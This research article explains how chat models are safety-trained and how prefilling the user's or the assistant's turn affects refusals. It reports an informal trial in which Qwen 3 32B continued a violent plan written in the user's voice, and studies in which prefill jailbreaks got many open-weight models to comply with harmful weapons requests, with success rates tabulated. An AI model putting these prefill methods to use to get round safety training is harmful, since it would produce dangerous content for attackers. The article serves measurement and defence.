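# Prefilling the user's turn with harmful text: does safety training hold when a chat model writes as the user?

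## Chat roles, prefilling and safety training

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Qwen to answer as an assistant and to refuse certain requests, like those for help building a bomb. These language models can also write the user's side of a conversation. One way to test whether safety training holds in that role is to give a model the opening of a dangerous message, labelled as the user's, and have it write the rest. If the model changes course, that suggests safety training has altered more than what it writes as the assistant. If it continues the dangerous message, the training may mainly affect what it writes in the assistant role. The evidence so far is limited and mostly informal. In one informal trial, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B tended to continue the message and sometimes added, still as the user, that it meant no harm. Interpreting this evidence requires some knowledge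 of how chat models work.

### One stream of tokens

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. This procedure doesn't distinguish a user from an assistant, so chat software applies a chat template, a fixed format that turns the whole conversation into one stream of text with special marker tokens between the parts.

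Suppose a developer's standing instruction (the "system" message) is to be a helpful assistant, a user asks "What is the capital of Peru?" and the assistant answers "Lima." In the format that Qwen models use, each turn consists of an opening marker, a role name ("system", "user" or "assistant"), the text of the message and a closing marker. The opening marker and the role name together make up the role header. The software writes the system turn, the user turn and the assistant's role header. The model then produces "Lima", a full stop and a closing marker, which is the software's cue to stop sampling and wait for the human. In the format that Anthropic documented for an early interface to Claude, the developer sent the entire conversation as one raw string, with the plain words "Human" and "Assistant" as headers.

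The model computes next-token probabilities at every position in the stream, including those inside the user's question. After "What is the capital of", it assigns some probability to "Peru" and some to "France". In ordinary use nobody samples from these predictions, because a real person has already typed the words. If the software leaves the user's turn open and starts sampling there, the model writes the user's message. Only the header, the surrounding text, and what the model has learned to predict after each distinguish the two roles.

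### What post-training scores

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two phases of training. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum conversations continue. The result is a base model. To predict a forum thread well, it has to model the people in the thread, including their aims and ways of writing, so it can already write either side of a dialogue. It can even serve as a crude assistant. Marks and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request and let the base model continue the pattern.

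In post-training, the second phase, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its weights so that the assistant's responses improve by the developers' standards. Marks and colleagues describe this as reinforcing helpful and accurate responses and downweighting inaccurate or harmful ones. Qwen's *Key Concepts* gives the same outline for Alibaba's models, with post-training meant to align them with human preferences. The model also learns to refuse dangerous requests in this phase. Developers can train it on examples of such requests followed by polite refusals, or have it respond to them many times and reward the responses that decline.

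In both methods the thing under correction is the assistant's text. For training on example dialogues, the usual way to arrange this is loss masking. Training minimises a number, the loss, that is large when the model gives low probability to the tokens in the example:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The mask $m_t$ is 1 on the assistant's tokens and 0 on the user's. In a six-token example, the user writes "Capital of Peru?" and the assistant answers "Lima." The example uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms, and omits the template's markers to keep the sum short.

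| Token | Role | $m_t$ | Probability | $-\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | user | 0 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| of | user | 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Peru | user | 0 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| ? | user | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Lima | assistant | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| . | assistant | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

With the mask, the loss is 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33. Without it, the loss would be 10.05, and nearly all of that would come from the user's words, since it's hard to guess which country a stranger will ask about. Developers mask the user's words partly because they want a model that answers questions well and have little use for its ability to guess them. If the probability of "Peru" fell to one in a million and nothing else changed, the masked loss would still be 0.33.

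When the question is a dangerous request and the answer is a refusal instead of "Lima," the model learns to produce the refusal's tokens. The request's tokens don't count toward the loss, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalized for writing such a request. From this alone, one would expect the model to keep predicting dangerous users' messages about as well as the base model did. That wouldn't be a mistake, because people do send such messages, and someone who has typed the first half of one will probably type the second half.

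The arithmetic isn't the whole story, though, for two reasons. The mask removes the user's tokens as targets but keeps them as inputs. To refuse the right requests, the model has to pick up the danger while it processes the user's message, and training reshapes that processing in order to get the later refusal right. Besides, one set of weights produces both roles. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of $\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, that is, the direction in which to nudge the weights to make token $x_t$ more likely. After one small training step of size $\eta$, the log-probability of a user token $x_s$ changes by approximately

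$$\eta \sum_t m_t \, (g_s \cdot g_t)$$

The sum runs only over assistant tokens, but the change it gives is for a user token. That change is zero only if the updates that make the assistant's tokens more likely have no net effect on the user's. If the model uses the same internal mechanism to write "I can't help with that" in either role, training the assistant to write it makes the user more likely to write it too. If the mechanism depends heavily on the assistant's header, little carries over. The formula doesn't determine which case holds for a given model, so finding out requires starting a user turn and seeing what the model writes.

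Some developers set every $m_t$ to 1 and train on the user's words as well as the assistant's, while others mask everything except the final reply of a long conversation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is trained to favor those that score well. This normally trains only on the tokens the model wrote, so it effectively masks the user's. Companies often don't publish these details, so masking is a reasonable default assumption for Qwen and Claude, but it isn't an established fact about either.

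### Two kinds of prefill

A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of a turn and that the model must continue. It appears where the model's own text would otherwise have been.

An assistant-turn prefill goes after the assistant's header. In an example from the documentation for that early Claude interface, the user says hello, the developer starts the reply with "Hello, my name is", and the model continues with "Claude" and an offer of help. A user-turn prefill goes after the user's header, without the marker that would close the turn. In an invented example, the prefill is "I'm trying to bake bread, but my oven", and the model completes the user's message with "only goes up to 180 degrees. Can I still make a sourdough loaf?" before any assistant turn has begun.

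That missing marker determines whose words the model writes next. If the user's turn contains a dangerous half-sentence and is then closed and followed by the assistant's header, the model is replying to a harmful request, which is the situation it was trained for. If the turn is left open, the model writes the next token as the person making the request. The two prompts differ only by a few formatting tokens.

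Prefilling differs from inserting a made-up message earlier in the conversation. A developer can often insert a complete assistant reply that the model never gave, followed by the marker that ends the turn. This reply can also influence what comes next, but the model starts a new turn after it, whereas with a prefill the model continues from the middle of a sentence.

### Who can prefill

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, controls the full text of the conversation and can leave any turn unfinished for the model to continue. A critic of the limits on commercial services, writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly, notes that developers with a local open-weight model can edit or generate both the user's and the model's messages as they like. Kien Do (2026), a software developer at the security research group TrendAI Research, lists the common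 server programs Ollama, vLLM and TGI as accepting assistant prefills, because by default they don't check which role the last message has.

On hosted services, the developer sends a list of messages with role labels and the company's server applies the template, so the company decides whether the last message can stay open. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* used to recommend prefilling the assistant's turn to skip preambles, force a format such as JSON, and keep Claude in character during role-play. That ended with Claude Opus 4.6, which launched without the feature on 5 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). According to Anthropic's guide *Prompting best practices*, Claude 4.6 models and all later ones, as well as Claude Mythos Preview, return an error if the last message in a request is a partial assistant reply.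 Earlier models still accept one, but they are going out of service. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, which leaves Claude Haiku 4.5 as the only model of that generation on the guide's list of current models. Complete assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation are still allowed.

Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. Its explanation doesn't cite safety, although its list of old uses includes avoiding unnecessary refusals. OpenAI staff have cited safety directly. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a forum thread from the GPT-4o period, an OpenAI engineer wrote that the company had no plans to allow prefilling, though developers would like it, because it is so effective that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training".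 In *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, Sanders urged Anthropic to switch prefilling off because no model he knew of resisted it perfectly, and because each company that still offered it gave the others less reason to withhold it.

This was before Anthropic's change, and a reply, evidently from Anthropic's side, gave one reason for keeping the feature: the company thought that its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen what goes into and comes out of Claude, would hold up against prefills. The O'Reilly article takes a similar line, accepting that prefill attacks work but arguing that providers could catch them with the classifiers many already run, and that developers lose a cheap way of making output reliable. Both sides of this dispute take it for granted that control over the assistant's first words weakens its refusals. They disagree about where to put the defence.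 (How often such prefills succeed varies enormously between models and methods of scoring.)

Several other companies still accept assistant-turn prefills. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* offers them as a beta feature and also lets the caller write the start of the model's private reasoning. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, calls its version Partial Mode and suggests it for uses such as a customer-service bot that must open every reply with a set greeting. Alibaba Cloud's *Partial mode* gives code completion as a typical use. Huawei Cloud also supports prefills. In one of its two request formats, the developer turns one setting on to keep the final message open and turns another off so that the server doesn't add a new assistant header. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a guide for a tool that passes requests to many companies' models, lists Mistral as supporting prefills,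 though it also lists Anthropic without mentioning the newer Claude models.

Whether a model accepts prefills on the big cloud resellers often depends on the server that handles the request rather than on the model. In Do's tests, Amazon's Bedrock required the last turn to be the user's. Google's Vertex AI allowed prefills for Gemini but blocked them for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o accepted them when reached through a proxy to Microsoft's Azure, even though OpenAI's own service doesn't allow them.

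None of these documented features extends to the user's turn. DeepSeek allows its prefix setting only on assistant messages, and Moonshot AI, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud all require the message being continued to have the assistant role. Asking a hosted model to write what a user might say next doesn't get around this, because the words would still come after the assistant's header, where the model has learned to refuse. So in practice, outside researchers run the user-turn test on open-weight models, and for a model like Claude they depend mostly on what the company's staff choose to publish.

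## The user-turn test and its results on Qwen 3 and Gemma 4

The informal trial on Qwen 3 32B appeared in 2026, along with a shorter look at Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. The researcher wanted to know whether the assistant has a special place in a chat model. The motive was AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account) rather than security.

A persona is the set of traits, style and apparent aims that a character shows in a model's text. A chat model can write many personas, including pirates, novelists and the person typing the questions. Companies that study a model's welfare mostly interview the assistant. If the assistant is only one of many characters, those interviews leave out the others, including the user, who may deserve as much or as little attention as the assistant. An older essay by the research organisation Rethink Priorities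 argues for a similar symmetry on the grounds that the model processes both sides of the conversation in the same way, so it has no obvious reason to identify with either.

Post-training is the main reason to doubt the symmetry. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training selects and refines one character, the assistant, from the many that the model learned to write in pre-training. That could make the assistant special in a fairly mild way, such as being more stable than other characters over a long conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied this stability in three models, including Qwen 3 32B, by finding directions in their internal activations that correspond to characters such as an editor or a jester. It warns that models can drift away from the assistant. The trial tested for a stronger effect, which its author called dominance, where the assistant's traits appear in text that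 the model writes as somebody else.

To test dominance, the researcher had the model write as a user with harmful intentions. Harmlessness is among the traits that developers train hardest, so if any trait carries over from the assistant's turn to the user's, harmlessness is a good candidate.

### How the test works

The input begins with a system message containing the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, followed by an open user turn that starts with the prefill. In the published example, the prefill is one complete sentence announcing a violent plan and part of a second sentence about how to carry it out. The model continues the text until it ends the turn or reaches a length limit.

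Two prefills that describe the same plan could lead to reversals at different rates, depending on where they break off. A reversal is a continuation that abandons the harmful course the prefill set. In the example, the prefill stops where English grammar calls for the first step of the plan. The easiest way to finish the sentence is to name a step, even in a continuation that would otherwise reverse. A prefill that stopped at the end of a sentence would leave more room for a reversal.

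The natural comparison is with prefilling the assistant's turn. When someone starts a dangerous answer there, the model often refuses to finish it, though how often depends heavily on the model and the method.

### What Qwen 3 32B wrote

When writing as the user, Qwen mostly continued the harmful text. It produced potentially harmful text much more reliably in the user's turn than in the assistant's, and the researcher saw no general return to harmlessness. Qwen also had a weak tendency to follow the dangerous text with a disclaimer, still in the user's voice, that no harm was meant or that the interest was only curiosity. It could keep up a user's voice on harmless text too, including broken English, so the dangerous continuations weren't caused by the model losing track of the role.

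In the one dangerous transcript that the researcher published, the continuation supplies a vague first step and then becomes a request for help making the plan as destructive as possible. The next paragraph shifts to a hesitant, thinking-aloud style that resembles the private reasoning Qwen 3 writes before its answers. In it, the user asks more technical questions, then remarks that such devices do a lot of damage in real life and claims to be merely curious about the theory. More technical questions follow before the transcript breaks off mid-sentence.

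It would be easy to read the whole sequence as a gradual softening, from a plan to a request to idle curiosity. The change from plan to request probably has little to do with safety, though. People write to chatbots mainly to ask for things, so a good predictor of user messages should steer almost any opening toward a question. The professed curiosity is more interesting because it does change the user's stated motive. But it leaves the subject alone, and the questions after it are of the same kind as the questions before it. That makes it a disclaimer attached to a harmful continuation, and not a reversal. (Safety training is one possible cause of the disclaimer, but dangerous requests written by real people also contain excuses.)

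The researcher reported that Qwen produces potentially harmful instructions when it writes as the user, but the published continuation consists mostly of questions. It is harmful in its aim, though somebody looking for a recipe would learn almost nothing from it. Asking how to do something terrible and explaining how to do it both continue a dangerous message, but only the explanation gives readers information they could use. The finding about instructions rests on samples that the researcher didn't publish.

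### What Gemma 4 31B wrote

Gemma barely managed to write as a user. In one published transcript, the prefill says that the user has a problem and begins a new sentence with "I". Gemma filled the rest of the turn by repeating one short word well over a hundred times. In the other transcript, the prefill stops just before the "I". Gemma opened its private reasoning channel and then, still inside the user's turn, wrote the assistant's reply, which was sympathetic and included a numbered list of details the user might like to share. According to the researcher, Gemma usually did one of these two things.

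Rethink Priorities offers a possible explanation for the repetition. A phrase can be repeated in only one way but followed by something new in countless ways, so when a model can't tell what comes next, repetition may be the best prediction. Each repeat then makes the next more likely. The essay was about early language models such as GPT-2, which often got stuck in such loops on ordinary text. Gemma 4 is far better than GPT-2 at predicting text in general, so if this explanation applies, post-training would have damaged its predictions of users specifically. The researcher suspected that Google's post-training is more intensive than Alibaba's, but that is a guess. The sampling settings, which the trial's write-up doesn't report, could also be the cause, since loops are more common when the sampling program nearly always picks the most probable token.

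Checking only for dangerous text would wrongly give Gemma a perfect safety score. Both of its failures happened on harmless prefills. In one, it repeated a word, which can't show sensitivity to danger because the prefill contained none. In the other, it stopped writing as the user and returned to the assistant role it was trained in, so the good behaviour there was the assistant's, which was never in doubt. The test can show whether safety training has changed the users a model writes only if the model can write users. The trial includes no published example of Gemma continuing a dangerous message, so its result on that question is closer to "no data" than to "safe".

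### How much a few transcripts can show

The trial covers two models and gives no counts. Its author presented it as a cursory exploration and picked the transcripts to illustrate points, which is a reasonable way to find out what a model can write. But one transcript with a disclaimer shows only that Qwen sometimes writes disclaimers. Without counts, it is hard to justify words like "weak" or "much more reliably".

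Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody draws 20 continuations and finds a disclaimer in 3 of them. The observed rate $\hat p$ is 15%. A standard 95% interval for the true rate, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $z$ is 1.96. With $n = 20$ it runs from about 5% to 36%. At the bottom of that range disclaimers are a curiosity, and at the top they appear in more than a third of messages. Finding nothing is also less informative than it sounds. If none of the 20 continuations reverses, the true rate of reversal could still be as high as 16%.

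With 30 disclaimers in 200 samples, the interval shrinks to between 11% and 21%, but only if the samples are independent, and they usually aren't. If the 200 come from 10 prefills with 20 continuations each, one oddly worded prefill can account for many of the disclaimers. The usual correction divides the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of continuations per prefill and $\rho$ measures how alike continuations of the same prefill are. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so the 200 samples give about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 6% and 32%. It is therefore better to write many prefills than to sample many continuations from a few.

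### A controlled version

Nobody seems to have published a version of this test with counts, but one wouldn't be hard to design. It would first need a better set of labels. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which studies attacks that prefill the assistant's turn, has another language model judge whether each response refused or complied. Those two labels work tolerably for an assistant's turn, but neither fits Gemma's repeated word well, or the Qwen transcript, which has a disclaimer in the middle of a harmful continuation.

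The test results fall under five labels. The examples here are invented and replace the dangerous plan with a harmless one, using the prefill "I'm going to eat my sister's birthday cake before the party. First I'll".

| Label | What the continuation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful continuation | Keeps pursuing the plan | "wait until everyone is in the garden, then start at the back." |
| Reversal | Abandons the plan, still as the user | "have to calm down. No, I can't do that to her." |
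| User-voice disclaimer | Denies bad intent, still as the user | "need a fork. I wouldn't really do it, I just wonder who'd notice." |
| Role switch | Answers the user instead of writing as the user | "It sounds like you're tempted! Here are some other desserts." |
| Breakdown | Stops making sense | "cake cake cake cake cake" |

Scorers need to mark disclaimers separately, because a disclaimer can come with either a harmful continuation or a reversal. It would also help to note whether a harmful continuation contains usable detail or just a harmful aim. The length limit should be generous and the same for every model. Qwen's disclaimer came only after a couple of paragraphs, so a limit of 50 tokens would have missed it.

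Because of role switches and breakdowns, percentages also need a stated denominator. For example, if 60 of 100 continuations break down, 10 switch roles, 24 continue the plan and 6 reverse, the reversal rate is 6% of all continuations but 20% of the 30 in which the model stayed in the role. Both figures are worth reporting, since the first describes the model's overall output and the second is more relevant to the question about the user persona.

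Next, the two turns should get the same text. The trial's prefill announces a plan in the first person, which is natural from a user but bizarre from an assistant, so a difference between the turns might come from that oddity. The opening of a how-to guide is a better choice because a user might paste one in and an assistant might write one. The earlier conversation has to match as well. In a typical attack on the assistant's turn, a harmful request comes first and the prefill is a few words of agreement. If only the assistant's turn follows a harmful request, a difference between the turns could come from the request rather than the role.

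The test also needs a baseline without the dangerous text. For the assistant's turn, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* subtracts the model's compliance rate on the bare request from its compliance rate after a prefill, so the result doesn't count answers the model would have given anyway. For the user's turn, the nearest equivalent is a set of harmless prefills of the same form and length. If a model switches roles as often after a cake recipe as after a bomb plot, the dangerous content isn't causing the switch.

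The last comparison is between the post-trained model and its own base model. The closest thing to a controlled study of this so far is Nguyen (2026), *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, which tested matched pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It used a task that Marks and colleagues devised for Claude. The user describes one harmless and one harmful task and says that a coin flip will decide which one the assistant gets, and the message stops just before the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails the same probability. Nguyen paired each of 10 harmless tasks with each of 10 harmful ones and ran each pair in four arrangements, swapping the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, so that a general preference for the word "heads" would cancel out.

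Base models have no chat template, so it isn't clear what it would mean to run one inside the template's markers. Nguyen ran the base models only on plain text, and the post-trained models both on plain text and in their template. The harmful-continuation test could do the same, using plain speaker labels in place of the markers. It would then have six conditions: the base model in plain text, the post-trained model in plain text and the post-trained model in its template, each writing once as the user and once as the assistant. Nguyen also calculated uncertainty by task instead of treating all 400 prompts as independent, because results from the same task can be correlated. For the same reason, 200 continuations of 10 prefills provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones.

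### A worked example

Suppose the controlled test gives these rates of reversal. The figures are invented.

| Model | As the assistant | As the user |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 5% |
| Post-trained | 45% | 15% |
| Gain | 40 points | 10 points |

Post-training has added 40 points in the role it was aimed at and 10 points in the other role, so a quarter of the gain carries over:

$$\frac{15 - 5}{45 - 5} = 0.25$$

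The 15% has to be compared with the base model's rate, because people sometimes talk themselves out of things in writing and a base model will reproduce that. If the base model's user had also reversed 15% of the time, the post-trained model's 15% would mean that none of the gain had carried over.

The fraction can also be negative. As Nguyen points out, a model that learned about users from the dangerous requests in its safety training should expect more harmful content from users than its base model did. It would then reverse less often than the base model when writing as the user.

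With 200 independent samples in every cell, the 25% carry-over would have a 95% range of very roughly 10% to 40%. With 20 samples per cell, the user's column would contain one reversal for the base model and three for the post-trained model, too few to support any conclusion. The 25% figure also depends on measuring changes in percentage points. Post-training multiplies the assistant's odds of reversing by about 15.5 and the user's by about 3.4, and comparing the logarithms of those factors gives a carry-over of 44%. Neither scale is the right one, so it would be wise to publish all four rates as well as the fraction.

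Odds are useful for comparing the trial with Nguyen's results, which at first seem to point the other way. The base models gave the two sides of the coin roughly equal probability, but most of the post-trained ones favored whichever side led to the harmless task, and the larger models in a family usually favored it more. The post-trained Qwen 2.5 32B gave the harmless side a probability of about 79%. The assistant's preferences therefore strongly influenced the user's words in this model, which is an older relative of the one that went along with a violent plan.

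The two findings are compatible. A user could naturally type either result of a coin flip, so a small push can strongly affect which one the model writes. After a user has announced a violent plan, nearly all the evidence in the text favours the user continuing in the same way. A probability of 79% means odds of about 3.8 to 1, and the same push would raise a 5% chance of the user reversing to only about 17%. Someone who drew ten continuations would then see no reversals about one time in six. This calculation assumes that a preference about coin flips acts on reversals with the same strength, which nobody has checked, but it shows how a real effect could go almost unnoticed in an informal trial.

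Two of Nguyen's other results suggest further experiments. The first comes from models that other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, in conversations where the users asked benign questions. In these models the lean toward the harmless task shrank, and in Llama 3.1 8B it reversed for two of the three kinds of material. Running the harmful-continuation test on the same models would show whether user-turn reversals also depend on the assistant's character. If they do, reversals should become rarer when fine-tuning corrupts the assistant but keeps the users benign.

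The other result comes from OLMo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training. In the ordinary chat version, the lean appeared when the developers trained the model to prefer some chat responses over others. It never appeared in the version built for long reasoning, which was trained at the comparable stage on preferences about reasoning instead of chat conduct. Qwen 3 32B is also a reasoning model, which may partly explain why the users it wrote were so little affected, though one pair of models is weak evidence for this.

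*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G, 2026) studies the assistant's special status without using dangerous text, by comparing self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own output from other text, across different personas. This work doesn't show how often Qwen 3 or Gemma 4 would reverse in the user's turn.

### Security

The user-turn test gives an attacker very little in practice, though a model that will write a would-be bomber's half of a conversation may sound like a security hole. The test requires control over the raw input, which in effect means having the weights, and anyone who has those can prefill the assistant's turn instead. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* describes prefilling the assistant's turn as a powerful jailbreak. It is also more useful to an attacker, because the assistant's turn is where answers go. Without further steering, a model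 writing the user's turn tends to produce questions, as in the Qwen transcript.

Someone with the weights doesn't need prefills. The attack prefills in the same paper's experiments, 23 for every harmful prompt, came from an "abliterated" copy of Gemma 3 12B, which had been altered to remove its refusals. A person who can run Qwen 3 32B at home can run a model like that just as easily.

An attacker could still try the user's turn when attacks on the assistant's turn fail, for example by starting a how-to guide there instead of a request. How much usable detail that would produce has to be measured, which is a reason to label detail separately from intent. The concern would be more serious if a developer trained an open-weight model to resist prefills only in the assistant's turn, because the user's turn would then be easier to attack. For now, the test is mainly a diagnostic for developers,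 who can't learn the same thing from the assistant's refusals alone.

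## How often models turn back when the assistant's answer is prefilled

The user-turn result from Qwen 3 32B is hard to interpret without knowing how assistants behave when somebody starts a dangerous answer for them. According to *what would it mean if assistants are privileged*, the post that reports the Qwen trial, an assistant whose answer is prefilled this way "will often reverse course", but the post gives no figures. Larger studies of assistant-turn prefills report that the attack succeeds on nearly every harmful request. These claims conflict less than they appear to, mainly because the largest study gives the attacker many tries and counts some reversals as successes.

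### What a prefill does to the probabilities

Let $x$ be the request and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ the tokens of the answer. Normally the model samples $y_1$ from $P(y_1 \mid x)$, then $y_2$ from $P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$, and so on. A prefill fixes the first $k$ tokens, written $\hat{y}_{1:k}$. The first token that the model gets to choose is then

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

Prefilling the assistant's answer changes only the text that the model conditions on, not its weights, but this can be enough to turn a model that nearly always refuses into one that rarely does.

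Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bookshop trains its chatbot not to reveal the endings of detective novels. Out of 100 answers to a customer who asks who did it, 95 decline immediately and 5 begin "The murderer is". Of those five, four give the name and one breaks off with an apology. The chatbot therefore spoils the book 4% of the time. If the customer can prefill those three words, the chance becomes

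$$P(\text{name} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}) = \frac{P(\hat{y}_{1:k}, \text{name} \mid x)}{P(\hat{y}_{1:k} \mid x)} = \frac{0.04}{0.05} = 80\%$$

The prefill rules out the 95 answers that decline at the start, leaving only the apology halfway through as protection. We can therefore infer very little from a model's ordinary refusal rate about how often it will turn back. That depends on how it continues from openings it rarely writes itself, and it may have had little practice with those in safety training.

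A prefill can work without disguising the request. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that when a prefilled model complies with a harmful request, its internal activations still represent the request as harmful, just as strongly as they do for requests it refuses.

The same formula describes a user-turn prefill. In that case $x$ is the system message and $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ is the start of the user's message.

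### An early demonstration

Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, tested prefilled answers on the chat versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, two early open-weight models. They used 485 harmful requests and two kinds of prefill. The shorter prefills only expressed agreement and came from the same dataset as the requests. The longer ones, written by another model, also began the requested content and stopped mid-sentence. The researchers expected the longer prefills to work better because a model has trouble switching to a refusal in the middle of a sentence that already complies with the request.

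One of the researchers judged 0.4% of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's answers harmful with no prefill, 35% after a prefill of plain agreement, and 91% after the longer prefills. An automated judge rated about 85% of Vicuna's answers harmful with either kind of prefill.

The automated judge did less well on Llama 2, where it rated 66% of the answers harmful, compared with Vega and colleagues' 91%. They thought it put too much weight on apologetic phrases. They counted an answer as harmful even if the model backtracked after providing harmful content, because an attacker who has the content doesn't care about the apology. This rule is sensible for measuring security, but it means that their 91% includes some answers in which the model did turn back.

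### Fifty open-weight models

The largest study so far is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of the safety organisation FAR.AI. They tested 50 models from six providers, mainly on ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, largely about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They devised or collected 23 prefill strategies and produced five variants of each for every request, or 115 attempts per request.

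Two judge models scored each answer without seeing the prefill. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored answers from 0 to 5 on how much they would help somebody do harm, and the researchers rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1. An answer needed at least 0.8 (4 out of 5) to count as a success. Qwen3Guard only labelled answers harmful or not. The main results use the lower of the two scores, so an answer counts as a success only if it meets both judges' criteria.

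Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. One is the share of requests for which the single best strategy worked with at least one of its five variants. The other is the share for which any of the 115 attempts worked. For comparison, they sent each request 115 times with no prefill, divided the answers into 23 sets of five and reported the best set. The table gives the results for six recent large models and for Qwen 3 32B, the model in the user-turn trial.

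| Model | No prefill, best set of 5 | No prefill, any of 115 | Prefill, best strategy (5 tries) | Prefill, any of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 54% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15% | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8% | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 1% | 32% | 75% |
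| Qwen 3 32B | 28% | 66% | 82% | 98% |

Prefilling clearly makes models more likely to comply. With the same number of tries, it raised the share of requests Kimi K2 Thinking complied with from 9% to 100%. Bigger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family. In the 2507 Thinking series of Qwen 3, they were less safe. The smallest model complied at least once on 70% of requests, and the largest on 84%. Vega and colleagues had found the opposite in Llama 2, where the larger model resisted somewhat better.

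In reasoning models, a prefill can go either in the private reasoning or in the final answer. For most of these models, including Qwen 3 32B, the figures in the table come from prefilling the reasoning. Successful attacks typically produced harmful content in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues still counted attacks that ended in a refusal as successes, because the reasoning contained well-organised instructions or code. In their written policy for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, they also instructed the model to ignore any refusal that comes before or after harmful detail.

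The two judges didn't always agree. In one published example, Qwen3-Next Thinking wrote a harmful list in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored this 0.8, high enough to count as a successful attack, while Qwen3Guard labelled it harmless. Disagreements like this may explain why the model looks so robust in the table. The best strategy succeeded on at least 88% of requests with either judge alone, but on only 32% when both had to agree. Whether the model is fairly safe or very unsafe seems to depend a lot on how one classifies responses that include harmful content and then refuse.

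OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B turned back more convincingly when the researchers prefilled its reasoning. It usually noted that the request was disallowed and then refused, and at least one of the 115 attempts worked on only 25% of requests. The 100% in the table comes from prefilling the final answer with no reasoning before it. At least in this model, much of the ability to recover seems to depend on reasoning before answering.

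The researchers used only automated judges and didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. They reviewed some of the judgments by hand and found a few errors in both directions, but not enough to change the overall pattern.

### One attempt or 115

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

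If a model resists a prefill four times out of five, $p$ is 20%, and the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. With 115 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is less than one in a hundred billion. It would therefore be accurate to say both that the model usually resists a single attempt and that it complies with essentially every request if the attempt is repeated enough times.

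Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise researchers for comparing these two kinds of rate directly, which they liken to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. In one experiment, they sent Llama 2 7B plain requests with no attack, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests, a higher rate than many elaborate attacks had achieved on that model in an earlier comparison.

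The attempts aren't actually independent draws with the same chance of success, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. All three cases below have an average success rate of 20% per attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt (invented) | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 115 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every request | 20% | 67% | almost 100% |
| 40% on half the requests, 0% on the rest | 20% | 46% | 50% |
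| 100% on a fifth of the requests, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

For 66% of requests, at least one of 115 tries without prefills worked on Qwen 3 32B. If all requests had been equally vulnerable, each try would have had about a 0.9% chance of working, and a set of five tries would have worked on about 5% of requests. The best of the 23 sets worked on 28%. Choosing the best set inflates that figure a little, but not nearly enough to explain the gap, so tries must have worked fairly often on some requests and almost never on others.

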